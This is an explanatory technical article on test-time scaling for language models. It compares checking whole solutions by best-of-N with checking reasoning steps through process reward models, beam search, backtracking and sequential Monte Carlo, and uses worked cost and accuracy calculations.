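# Checking Whole Solutions or Checking Reasoning Steps: When Each Makes Better Use of Verification Effort

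## The two ways of checking and how their cost is counted

Best-of-N sampling and step-guided search are forms of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation on a language model's answer after training. Both pair a generator, the language model that writes solutions, with a verifier, which is a model, program or test that judges a solution or part of one. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. In step-guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions and the system uses the scores to choose which ones the generator continues. Developers use both methods mainly for mathematics and programming, where a model often succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

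Frequent checks can stop a bad solution before the generator has used much computation on it, but they also use computation that could have produced more solutions. Which effect is larger depends on how good the verifier is, where mistakes occur, and how much computation each check takes. People measure that computation in several units that are not equivalent.

### One problem, four solutions

Suppose the generator is given this problem: "A bakery bakes 6 trays of 15 rolls. It sells two thirds of them in the morning at $2 each and the rest in the afternoon at half price. Ingredients cost $45. What is the profit?" It writes four answers, each with five steps. A step is one unit of written reasoning. In this example it is a line of arithmetic. Elsewhere it is often a paragraph, or a single action if the model works as an agent.

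| Step | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Sample D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rolls baked | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2. Sold in the morning | 60 | 30 (wrong) | 60 | 60 |
| 3. Morning income | $120 | $60 | $120 | $120 |
| 4. Afternoon income | $30 | $60 | $60 (wrong) | $60 (wrong) |
| 5. Profit | $105 | $75 | $135 | $135 |

Only sample A is correct. B swaps the morning and afternoon shares, and C and D leave out the half price. In these three, every line after the error follows correctly from the ones before it, so a verifier that checked only step 5 would find nothing wrong in any of the four samples.

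Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier. It returns the most common final answer, here $135, which is wrong. Best-of-4 gets the problem right if the verifier ranks A first. The chance that at least one of N samples is correct is called coverage, or pass@N, and it is an upper limit on the accuracy of both methods. If the generator had not produced A, there would have been no correct sample to choose.

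Beam search is the usual form of step-guided search. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, illustrate it with a beam size of 4 and a beam width of 2. With those settings, the generator writes four versions of step 1 of the bakery problem, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best two. The generator then continues each of those in two ways, making four again. If B's slip appears among the second steps, a good verifier gives it a low score and the generator never writes the three lines that would have followed. This repeats until there are four complete solutions, and the system uses their step scores to pick an answer. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, instead take a majority vote among the finished beams.

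The generator writes 20 steps under both beam search and best-of-4, but beam search shifts effort from partial solutions with low scores to those with high ones. The risk is that the verifier underrates a correct second step and the system permanently discards that path. In best-of-4, the generator finishes every path before the verifier checks it.

### Where trained verifiers came from

A program could check the bakery's arithmetic, but most reasoning has no such program, so researchers train models called verifiers instead. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, set the pattern. The team collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A generator model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, the team marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and a second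 model, the verifier, learned to predict the mark. For each test problem, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

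A verifier of this kind is an outcome reward model (ORM), which normally gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two, again on GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and the PRM was trained on those marks to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Each verifier's scores were then used to weight a vote among 96 complete solutions. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, compared with 22.3% for plain majority voting, so the kind of label made little difference to final answers. One reason may be that the ORM had learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of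 the time, but matched its own outcome labels only 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose after each step. This raised the final-answer error by 1 to 2%, and they went back to choosing among full solutions. The trial was an early direct comparison of the two ways of using a verifier, but it was preliminary and used short problems, so it is only weak evidence against checking at every step.

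*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 finished solutions to each. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The large PRM and ORM were trained on different data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A smaller experiment used the same training solutions and varied only the labels, and step labels again gave better results.

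*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) showed that a verifier trained on labels for each step judges finished solutions better than one trained only on final answers. Despite the paper's title, the verifier's scores were used only after the generator had finished each solution, so the results leave open whether a verifier should interrupt the generator partway through.

### Three decisions that look like one

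The designer of such a system decides what the verifier scores, when the system acts on the scores, and how it distributes the calls. Descriptions of the field often don't separate these decisions. The contrast between outcome-level and process-level verification concerns what gets scored, but *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes it as a matter of "when verification occurs".

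Lightman's PRM shows the difference. It reads a finished solution once, in a single forward pass, and that one reading yields a score at the end of every step. The score for the solution is the product of the step scores, which stands for the probability that every step is correct. Say the PRM gives sample A the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98. The product is 0.85. Sample C might get 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.30, for a product of 0.05, and A wins. The verifier has scored every step of every sample and still done nothing except pick among finished solutions. (The product counts slightly against solutions with many steps. Taking the lowest step score instead gave Lightman and colleagues 77.6%, so little hangs on the formula.)

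The same PRM could also score a solution while it is being written, as in beam search, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists both uses. An ORM could score unfinished solutions too. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues produces a score after every token (the word fragment that models read and write), and the ORM of Uesato and colleagues produces one after every step. In those works the two kinds of verifier differ in their training labels, and *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise defines PRMs by step-level supervision and the combining of step scores. Knowing whether a verifier is called a PRM or an ORM is therefore not enough to tell how a system uses it.

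Uniform step checking calls the verifier at every step or at a fixed interval, regardless of what the step contains. Selective step checking calls it only at steps flagged by a signal that takes less compute than the verifier. In the bakery problem, the mistakes occur at steps 2 and 4, so checking only those steps could reduce the calls per path from five to two. The locations of the mistakes aren't known in advance, so selective checking has to rely on the signal to guess them.

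### Five units of cost

The simplest unit of verification effort is the verifier call, which is one request for a judgement. Tokens measure the text that the models process, though many studies count only the tokens the models generate. FLOPs count the arithmetic operations inside the models, so they account for model size. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations to process T tokens. Effort can also be measured in money, which depends on the provider's prices or on the hardware, or in waiting time, which is what the user notices.

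Suppose the bakery problem is 60 tokens long, each step is 40 tokens, and the generator and verifier have 7 billion parameters each. A scoring verifier reads the text and returns a number, while a written verifier writes a critique of, say, 300 tokens before giving its verdict. The cache in the table stores text a model has already processed so that the model doesn't have to process it again. The generator has a cache in every case.

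| | Best-of-4, scoring verifier | Best-of-4, written verifier | Beam search, scoring verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Tokens written by both models | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Tokens the verifier reads, no cache | 1,040 | 1,040 | 3,600 |
| Tokens the verifier reads, with cache | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Total FLOPs, no verifier cache | 27 trillion | 43 trillion | 62 trillion |
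| Total FLOPs, with verifier cache | 24 trillion | 41 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Tokens written one after another | 200 | 500 | 200, with five stops |

Whether best-of-4 with a written verifier or beam search with a scoring verifier looks more efficient depends on what is counted. Best-of-4 makes one fifth as many calls, but beam search writes less than half as many tokens. Best-of-4 uses fewer FLOPs if the scoring verifier has no cache, and beam search uses fewer if it has one. The method that uses fewer FLOPs can still cost more money. If a provider charges five times as much for a written token as for a read one, the written verifier costs as much as 7,040 read tokens and the uncached beam search verifier only about 3,600, although beam search uses more FLOPs. A study could correctly report any of these figures as "cost".

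Real measurements show similar gaps. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model of 32 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, using 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs per problem. A scoring verifier of 1.5 billion parameters added 2% to that. A written verifier of 32 billion parameters, judging each solution once, needed 3.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs, more than writing the solutions took. Writing the solutions took 1,434 seconds and scoring them took 1.66 seconds, while writing two critiques per solution took 3,424 seconds. One verifier call could therefore take a twentieth of a second or nearly a minute. The gap was wider in time than in FLOPs because a model can read many tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time, which FLOPs do not capture.

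A token count can also leave out the verifier's computation. Huang and colleagues define token cost as the number of output tokens. Their generator has 1.5 billion parameters and their PRM has 7 billion, but a scoring PRM outputs almost no tokens, so the count barely reflects the larger model. They also measure total running time, which includes the time spent scoring.

*Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measures the monetary cost per token of running a model on one's own hardware by multiplying the number of graphics processors (GPUs) by the running time and dividing by the number of tokens generated. A 14-billion-parameter model ran only 1.7 times faster on average with four GPUs than with one, so the user waited less but each token cost more than twice as much.

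### A step call, a whole-solution call and the cache

Checking one step of a five-step solution takes more than a fifth of the tokens needed to check all five, because the verifier has to know what came before. To judge step 4 of sample C, it must read the problem, including the half price, and the three earlier lines. That makes 220 tokens, compared with 260 for the whole solution.

Suppose a problem has q tokens and its solution has S steps of s tokens each. Without a cache, checking after every step means reading Sq + sS(S + 1)/2 tokens per path, while one check at the end reads q + sS. For the bakery problem, that is 900 tokens against 260. For a solution with 50 such steps, it is 54,000 against 2,060, about 26 times as many. With a cache, the verifier processes only the newest step each time, so the total is the same as for one check at the end. This is why beam search and best-of-4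 with a scoring verifier use the same number of FLOPs in the table once both have a cache.

Practice doesn't always match that ideal. According to *KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), existing PRMs process the entire text afresh at every call, and a PRM as large as the generator roughly doubles the total computation. For long texts, the 2PT rule understates the computation because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the square of the length. The paper's verifier, a lightly modified version of the generator, avoids the second reading by processing a single extra token against the generator's existing cache of the text. At 8 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of text, this cuts the time per call from 172 milliseconds to 4.6, with about the same accuracy as a PRM that reads the text.

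This saving requires the generator and verifier to share an architecture, and whoever runs the verifier needs access to the generator's cache, which a customer of a hosted model may not have. An adapter between different model families works, but in searches it lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. According to *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, two verifiers can share a cache only if their input tokens and stored states are identical; starting from the same frozen model is not enough. *ETS* (2025) notes that search branches with a common beginning share one cached copy of it, and each divergence adds to what the system must store, so a search that keeps varied candidates uses more memory than one that keeps near-duplicates.

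### Waiting

A cache does not remove the stops. In best-of-4, the generator can write all four samples in parallel, and the verifier runs once. Beam search cannot choose the best two of four candidates until the slowest has finished its step and been scored. Jeong and colleagues timed this on three sets of mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM on one GPU. The median share of running time lost to waiting ranged from roughly 20% to 55% and rose with problem difficulty.

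Whole-solution methods also trade computation against time. A system could sample one solution, check it, and stop if the verifier accepts it. If sample A came first, the bakery problem would take 200 written tokens instead of the 800 that best-of-4 uses, but if A came last, the user would wait through four solutions in a row. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that sampling one at a time saves the most generations but is slow, and settles on two batches. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods that use no verifier. Letting a model write one longer solution was more efficient per token, but majority voting over parallel samples reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

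Speculative execution can recover some of the time lost in beam search by doing more computation. The generator continues a candidate as soon as its step is done, without waiting to learn whether the candidate will be selected. Jeong and colleagues found that, at a beam size of 4, this raised the average number of candidates in progress from about three to about six per request and increased verifier calls to two to three times the ordinary level. Answers came sooner when the machine had few users, but beyond eight simultaneous requests the extra work made speculative execution slower than plain beam search.

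## What theory predicts for perfect and imperfect verifiers

In the bakery example, best-of-4 and beam search each wrote 20 steps, regardless of the verifier's output. Theoretical work more often studies methods that continue until the verifier accepts, so the amount of computation depends on how often the generator fails. In whole-solution rejection, the generator writes a complete solution and starts over if the verifier rejects it. In stepwise rejection, the verifier checks each step as it is written, and the generator rewrites only the rejected step. The verifier only accepts or rejects, without ranking candidates, which makes the amount of computation easy to calculate.

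### One correct string

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A generator writes a string of D bits by coin flips, and only the all-zeros string is acceptable. A whole string is correct with probability 1/2<sup>D</sup>, so generating and checking whole strings takes 2<sup>D</sup> attempts on average. Each attempt takes D generator calls, one per bit, for an average total of 2<sup>D</sup> × D calls. If a perfect verifier checks each bit as it appears, each position takes two tries on average, for a total of 2D calls. For 10 bits, that is 10,240 calls when checking whole strings and 20 when checking each bit. For 30 bits, it is about 32 billion and 60.

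The reduction in generator calls depends on what the verifier can detect. Botta and colleagues assume a process verifier that accepts a partial string if and only if some continuation would make it acceptable. This requires more than spotting mistakes made so far. In the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to choose items whose weights add up to exactly a given number. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding the weights, but deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the number is as hard as solving the problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. With a perfect process verifier, the generator could solve it in at most two tries per item, but only because the verifier would decide whether each partial selection could still work. The paper counts generator calls but not the verifier's computation.

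A PRM trained on labels for correct and incorrect steps learns to judge whether a step is correct, which is easier than judging whether it leads to a solution. In a mathematics problem, it may accept a correct step in an approach that won't solve the problem, so the generator gets no signal to backtrack.

Botta and colleagues prove that for some generators, even a method smarter than restarting from nothing cannot close the gap without judging partial strings. In their construction, the generator has a secret string of D − 1 bits, and the task requires an output with an even number of ones. The generator's last bit makes the number of ones even if the preceding bits match the secret, and odd otherwise. Counting the ones in a finished string is easy, but every method without a process verifier needs at least 2<sup>D−1</sup> generator calls on average, because it learns nothing about the secret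 until it hits it.

### The break-even price of a check

Language models rarely face odds as bad as a coin flip at every step. Suppose a solution has T steps, and the generator gets each one right with probability p. A complete solution is right with probability p<sup>T</sup>. Whole-solution rejection with a perfect verifier therefore takes 1/p<sup>T</sup> checks and T/p<sup>T</sup> written steps on average. Stepwise rejection needs 1/p tries at each step, so it takes T/p checks and T/p written steps. For solutions of ten steps:

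| Chance that a step is right | Whole-solution checks | Whole-solution written steps | Stepwise checks | Stepwise written steps | Break-even price of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20 | 20 | none: stepwise always wins |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 2.1 written steps |
| 0.98 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0.23 written steps |

At p = 0.5, stepwise rejection needs fewer written steps and fewer checks. This is true only when p is below about 0.77. At p = 0.9, it saves 17.6 written steps but needs 8.2 more checks, so it reduces total effort only if a check takes less effort than writing about 2.1 steps. At p = 0.98, it saves two written steps but needs nine more checks, and the limit falls to about 0.23 steps.

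In general, the break-even point is T(1 − p<sup>T−1</sup>)/(Tp<sup>T−1</sup> − 1) written steps, as long as the denominator is positive. When errors are rare, this is close to T(1 − p), the average number of errors in a solution. A ten-step solution at p = 0.98 contains 0.2 errors on average, so there is little for the extra checks to catch. At the same accuracy per step, the break-even point rises to 1.8 written steps for a 50-step solution and about 76 for a 200-step one.

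In the bakery example, a step was 40 tokens and a written critique 300, so with models of equal size, one critique takes about as much compute as writing 7.5 steps, not counting what the verifier reads. At p = 0.9 and ten steps, whole-solution rejection takes as much compute as writing 50 steps, and stepwise rejection as much as writing 94. If the verifier instead gives a score and uses a cache, it processes only the 40 new tokens, which takes about as much compute as writing one step. Stepwise rejection then takes less compute than whole-solution rejection.

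### Where the assumptions matter

The table counts every verifier call equally. This suits a verifier whose compute hardly depends on the length of what it judges, such as one that writes a critique of fixed length. But a scoring model with a cache uses compute in proportion to the text written, so for that kind of verifier the table overstates the relative compute of step checking. With such a verifier, stepwise rejection uses less compute than the whole-solution method at every p below 1, though at p = 0.98 the whole-solution method uses only 20% more.

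The model also treats steps as independent, as does the formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which gives a chain of N steps with error rate ε a success probability of (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. Real errors cluster, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This clustering has a limited effect on the calculation if one error ruins a solution, because then only the error rate when all earlier steps are correct matters.

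Differences in difficulty between steps matter more. Suppose nine of the ten steps are certain and the generator gets the other right once in 100 tries. On average, whole-solution rejection writes 1,000 steps and makes 100 checks, while stepwise rejection needs 109 of each. Checking the hard step is worth almost any effort, but checking the other nine gains nothing. Stepwise rejection can also waste unlimited effort if a correct but awkward third step makes the fourth nearly impossible, because the generator keeps rewriting the fourth step when starting over might produce a better third one.

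Finally, the model leaves out recovery from errors. If the generator notices and repairs half of its own errors without lengthening the solution, the effective accuracy per step in whole solutions rises from 0.9 to 0.95. This helps a whole-solution verifier but not a step verifier that rejects every error immediately, so the break-even point falls from 2.1 written steps to 0.6.

### Checking every few steps

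Between one check per step and one per solution there are intermediate checking intervals. If a perfect verifier checks blocks of k steps and the generator rewrites a rejected block, the average cost is T/p<sup>k</sup> written steps and T/(kp<sup>k</sup>) checks. For ten steps at p = 0.9:

| Steps between checks | Written steps | Checks | Total cost if a check costs 1 written step | Total cost if a check costs 7.5 |
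|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 20.3 | 42.3 |
| 10 | 28.7 | 2.9 | 31.5 | 50.2 |

Checking at an intermediate interval takes the least total effort at both levels of effort per check. When checks take little effort, the best interval is roughly the square root of the ratio of effort per check to the error rate per step. Engineers use a similar rule to decide how often a long computer job should save its state. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact optimum of this kind for language-model agents and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its forecasts, fixed in advance from separate data, identified the best interval at every level of verification effort tested. A program did the checking, so the tests support the arithmetic of retries but provide little evidence about verifiers that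 make mistakes.

The same paper compares verification with repeated sampling at each stage. Without any feedback on correctness, the number of samples per stage has to grow with the logarithm of the number of stages, because a longer chain requires a lower error rate at each stage. A perfect check at each stage removes this logarithmic factor.

Logarithmic growth is often manageable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The 20-disk version takes just over a million moves, and one wrong move counts as failure. The system used no verifier. It sampled each move until one answer led every other by k votes, and it completed the task without an error. If the generator is right 90% of the time and has only one wrong alternative, a lead of eight votes takes about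 ten samples per move and leaves a 2.4% chance of any error in a million moves. Voting over complete solutions would not work at that length. The method requires that the right move be the most likely one at every step and that samples of the same move can be compared exactly, which is easier for disk moves than for paragraphs of a proof.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can err by rejecting correct work (false rejection) or accepting wrong work (false acceptance). For example, a 20-step solution with p = 0.9 might be checked by a verifier with 5% false rejection and 20% false acceptance at each check. These rates are illustrative, and real ones have to be measured for each verifier and task.

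In stepwise rejection, a newly written step is right and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An accepted step is right 97.7% of the time, and all 20 are right about 63% of the time. For whole solutions, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a solution is right with probability P, and the verifier accepts right ones at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, an accepted solution is right with probability τP/(τP + f(1 − P)). Here P is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so an accepted solution is right about 40% of the time. This is lower than with stepwise rejection because most complete solutions are wrong, which gives the verifier far more opportunities to accept a wrong one.

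Sampling more solutions doesn't help much. Among 16 solutions, at least one is right 87% of the time, but a random choice among the accepted ones is still right only about 40% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, in general, the verifier performs almost as if it were perfect when there are few samples, but accuracy reaches a ceiling as the number grows. Choosing the highest-scoring solution can do better than choosing at random if the verifier's highest scores are also its most reliable. Repeating the check on the same solution helps less than one would hope because the verifier's errors on that solution are not independent.

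The comparison so far gives both verifiers the same error rates, which there is no particular reason to expect. A verifier that sees a complete solution has more evidence, including the final answer. If that lowers its false acceptance to about 8%, the two methods draw level:

| Method | Accepted solutions that are right | Written steps | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, 20% false acceptance | 63% | 23 | 23 |
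| One verdict at the end, 20% false acceptance | 40% | 69 | 3.4 |
| One verdict at the end, about 8% false acceptance | 63% | 109 | 5.5 |
| 20 step verdicts at the end, all must pass | 63% | 289 | 289 |

At equal accuracy, the better whole-solution verifier uses less compute if a verdict takes more compute than writing about five steps. In the last row, the step verifier waits until the solution is finished and then judges all 20 steps. The accepted solutions are as reliable as with stepwise rejection, so the gain in reliability comes from making 20 judgements, while acting on them early reduces the amount of writing. A PRM that scores all steps in one pass, as the PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* did, gets the same reliability from a single call, but here the generator would have to write more than 14 solutions on average before one passed.

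In this setting, false rejections only cause some extra rewriting, but false acceptances accumulate. With 100 steps instead of 20, stepwise rejection at the same rates yields a correct solution only 10% of the time. Getting back to 63% would require a false acceptance rate of about 4% per step, a fifth of the former rate, because the solution is five times as long.

### How small errors grow over a long text

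Most PRMs return graded scores, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal score for a partial solution is the probability that the generator will finish correctly from there, called its value. A step-guided sampler chooses each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the score of the resulting partial solution. If the scores equal the true values, the sampler produces only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the generator would.

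Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier can't guarantee those proportions. Botta and colleagues give the example of random bit strings that must contain at least one zero. With three bits there are seven acceptable strings. The verifier rejects nothing before the last bit, because any shorter string can still be completed with a zero. It then forces 11 to become 110, so 110 appears a quarter of the time instead of a seventh.

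Trained scores are only approximately right, and the errors compound. In the first example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a text is acceptable if it has no c. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every acceptable partial text ending in a by a small factor, say 10%. The sampler should choose the letter a 50% of the time but chooses it 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, that means about 52 a's instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. Over 10,000 letters, it means about 5,240 instead of 5,000, a difference of 240 where chance would rarely produce one of more than 100. The sampler's output then has almost no overlap with the intended distribution. For a text of T letters and a relative error of ε in the scores, the distortion grows in proportion to ε√T until it reaches its maximum, where the two distributions no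 longer overlap.

Every text in that example is still acceptable, however, so someone who wants one right answer loses nothing. The second example lowers quality. The generator writes random bits, and the reward is the share of ones. The verifier's scores are correct but one step late, so each partial string gets the value it had before its newest bit. Every score is within a factor of two of the truth, but it doesn't help choose the current bit. The sampler writes ones half the time, while correct scores would raise that to 73%. The late score shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a method that only moves forward can't use that information.

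Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate another weakness of beam search, using strings of 20 bits and exact scores. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all zero, and nothing otherwise. The average reward after a 1 is twice the average after a 0, so if beam search keeps 512 or fewer candidates, it discards every string that starts with 0, and its final reward is 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the scores earns more than 1/3 on average. The example depends on graded rewards. If answers are either right or wrong and the search scores every continuation exactly, the highest-scoring continuation can still lead to a right answer. Errors in the scores are therefore the greater danger to beam search on mathematics problems with one correct answer.

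### Backtracking

If later information shows that an earlier step was bad, a method can delete that step. Botta and colleagues tried this with trained, imperfect verifiers. When the verifier rejected the text so far, their method erased the last few tokens and rewrote them with the generator's most likely choices, up to a fixed number of times. On a bracket-matching task, they started a small model from points where it had previously gone wrong. Adding the verifier and allowing up to four deletions of six tokens each raised the model's rate of correct completions from 33% to 92%.

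The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which a 7-billion-parameter code model wrote test cases for a Python function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. A rule-based verifier that made no mistakes reached only 71.9%, so the generator had become the limiting factor. Deleting ten tokens at a time gave 62.2%, worse than using no verifier. Choosing the best of several candidates for each line gave 68.4% with two candidates and 55.9% with eight. The measure penalises repeats, so part of that decline may be due to less varied test cases.

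Rohatgi and colleagues replace the fixed rules with a random walk, which they call VGB. The walk moves on a tree of all partial solutions, with the empty solution at the root and complete solutions at the leaves. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it either adds a step or deletes the last one. Deletion gets a weight equal to the score of the current partial solution, and each possible next step gets a weight equal to its probability under the generator times the score of the solution it would produce.

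Suppose the current partial solution has a score of 0.6. If the possible next steps also average 0.6, the walk is equally likely to go forward or back when it moves. If they average 0.2, the earlier score was probably too high, and the walk goes back three times out of four. The walk visits an overrated partial solution more often, but it also steps back from it more often, and in the long run the two effects cancel exactly. How often the walk visits each complete solution then depends only on the generator's probabilities and the final scores, although errors in the intermediate scores can slow the walk down.

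The guarantee requires that the check of complete solutions be exact and that every score of a partial solution be within a constant factor, 1 + ε, of its true value. The number of moves in a run then grows roughly as T<sup>2</sup>. A run ends on a complete solution with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), so the system may have to repeat it about T times, and the total number of moves grows as T<sup>3</sup>. A modification reduces this growth to T<sup>2</sup>. The error in the output can be made as small as desired and does not grow with length.

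That is exponentially better than whole-solution rejection as solutions get longer, but the advantage may not appear until they are quite long. At p = 0.9 and 100 steps, whole-solution rejection with a perfect verifier generates about 3.8 million steps and stepwise rejection generates 111. At the same length, T<sup>3</sup> is a million and T<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, before constant factors. Backtracking protects against bad scores, but it adds a lot of computation if the scores are good. In experiments on texts such as 32-token bracket strings and short test cases, Rohatgi and colleagues found that VGB usually matched the intended distribution better than forward-only sampling, but that the benefits largely required more computation.

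### How accurate the scores have to be

The constant-factor condition is stricter than it sounds because it applies to every partial solution, including ones absent from the verifier's training data. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that needs only average accuracy and no exact final check. The average must be taken over partial solutions from the target distribution, which for right-or-wrong tasks are those that lead to correct answers. The walk then takes up to about T<sup>5</sup> moves, and the guarantee is only that most good solutions will not be far rarer than they should be.

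High average accuracy on the generator's samples is not enough. Developers usually train these verifiers on such samples, and if correct solutions are rare, a verifier can do well on them while being uninformative along the few paths that lead to a correct solution. A small absolute error does not guarantee useful guidance either. When the chance of success is one in a million, a verifier that scores everything zero is off by only a millionth but provides no guidance.

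Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give a condition that looks much stricter. They define the Bellman error as the relative gap between each score and the average score of the possible next steps. Forward-only sampling stays close to the target if this gap is well below 1/(2T), or 0.5% for 100 steps. For a gap of ε, the worst-case computation for any method grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)<sup>2T/3</sup>. At 100 steps, that factor is about 2 for a gap of 1% and about 575 for a gap of 10%. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the computation is polynomial in the length instead of exponential.

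The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Gaps of 1/T between neighbouring scores compound over T steps to at most a constant factor between a score and the truth, which VGB tolerates. If the gaps are instead constant in size, they can compound to an exponentially large factor, and then no amount of backtracking is guaranteed to help. In the simple model with yes-or-no verdicts, the false acceptance rate also had to fall in inverse proportion to length.

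Backtracking happens one move at a time, so it is slow even on hardware that could run many attempts in parallel. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse a parallel alternative, sequential Monte Carlo. It resembles beam search, but after each step it draws the survivors at random in proportion to their scores instead of always keeping the best. They prove that it tolerates imperfect scores if good solutions don't depend on steps that the generator almost never writes and the scores are close to the truth on average over good partial solutions. For a solution of T steps, the number of candidates may have to grow as T<sup>2</sup>, but the waiting time grows only as T. One candidate is enough at any length when the scores are perfect, but when they are wrong by a constant factor, any method that chooses survivors without looking ahead needs a number of candidates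 that rises with length, if only very slowly.

Golowich and colleagues then tested the theory on 500 competition mathematics problems, with a generator of about 1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. With 32 candidates each, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, though this comparison doesn't count the extra verifier calls that sequential Monte Carlo makes while generating solutions. When they varied how sharply the PRM separated good partial solutions from bad ones, scores further from the theoretical ideal often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also some right ones. Losing some right ones doesn't hurt a user who needs only one correct answer, although it does hurt a sampler that has to reproduce every kind of correct solution.

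## How best to spend a budget on complete solutions

A comparison with a weak form of best-of-N makes step checking look better than it is. A designer who checks only complete solutions still decides how many to sample, which verifier to use, how often to call it on each solution, and when to stop. Majority voting is another option. A fair comparison tests step-guided search against the best-performing of these alternatives at the same compute budget.

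### Coverage, selection and the ceiling

The accuracy of best-of-N is coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) multiplied by the chance that the verifier picks a correct sample when there is one. The second factor can be much smaller than the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that on 128 competition problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached 98% with thousands of samples per problem, while majority voting stayed near 43%. On more than half of the problems, at least one sample was correct but majority voting did not select it.

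When the system returns a random accepted solution, the ceiling is the share of accepted solutions that are right. In the earlier notation this is τP/s, where s = τP + f(1 − P) is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. The same paper shows that the accuracy with N samples is

(τP/s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. It approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves only the ceiling.

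For example, take 100 problems. The generator solves 50 of them 80% of the time, 30 of them 10% of the time, and the last 20 only 1% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. The table gives the expected number of problems answered correctly, for two rates of false acceptance:

| Samples per problem | Problems with a correct sample | Answered correctly, 10% false acceptance | Answered correctly, 2% false acceptance |
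|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 59.3 |
| 16 | 77.4 | 64.4 | 73.0 |
| 64 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| 256 | 98.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |

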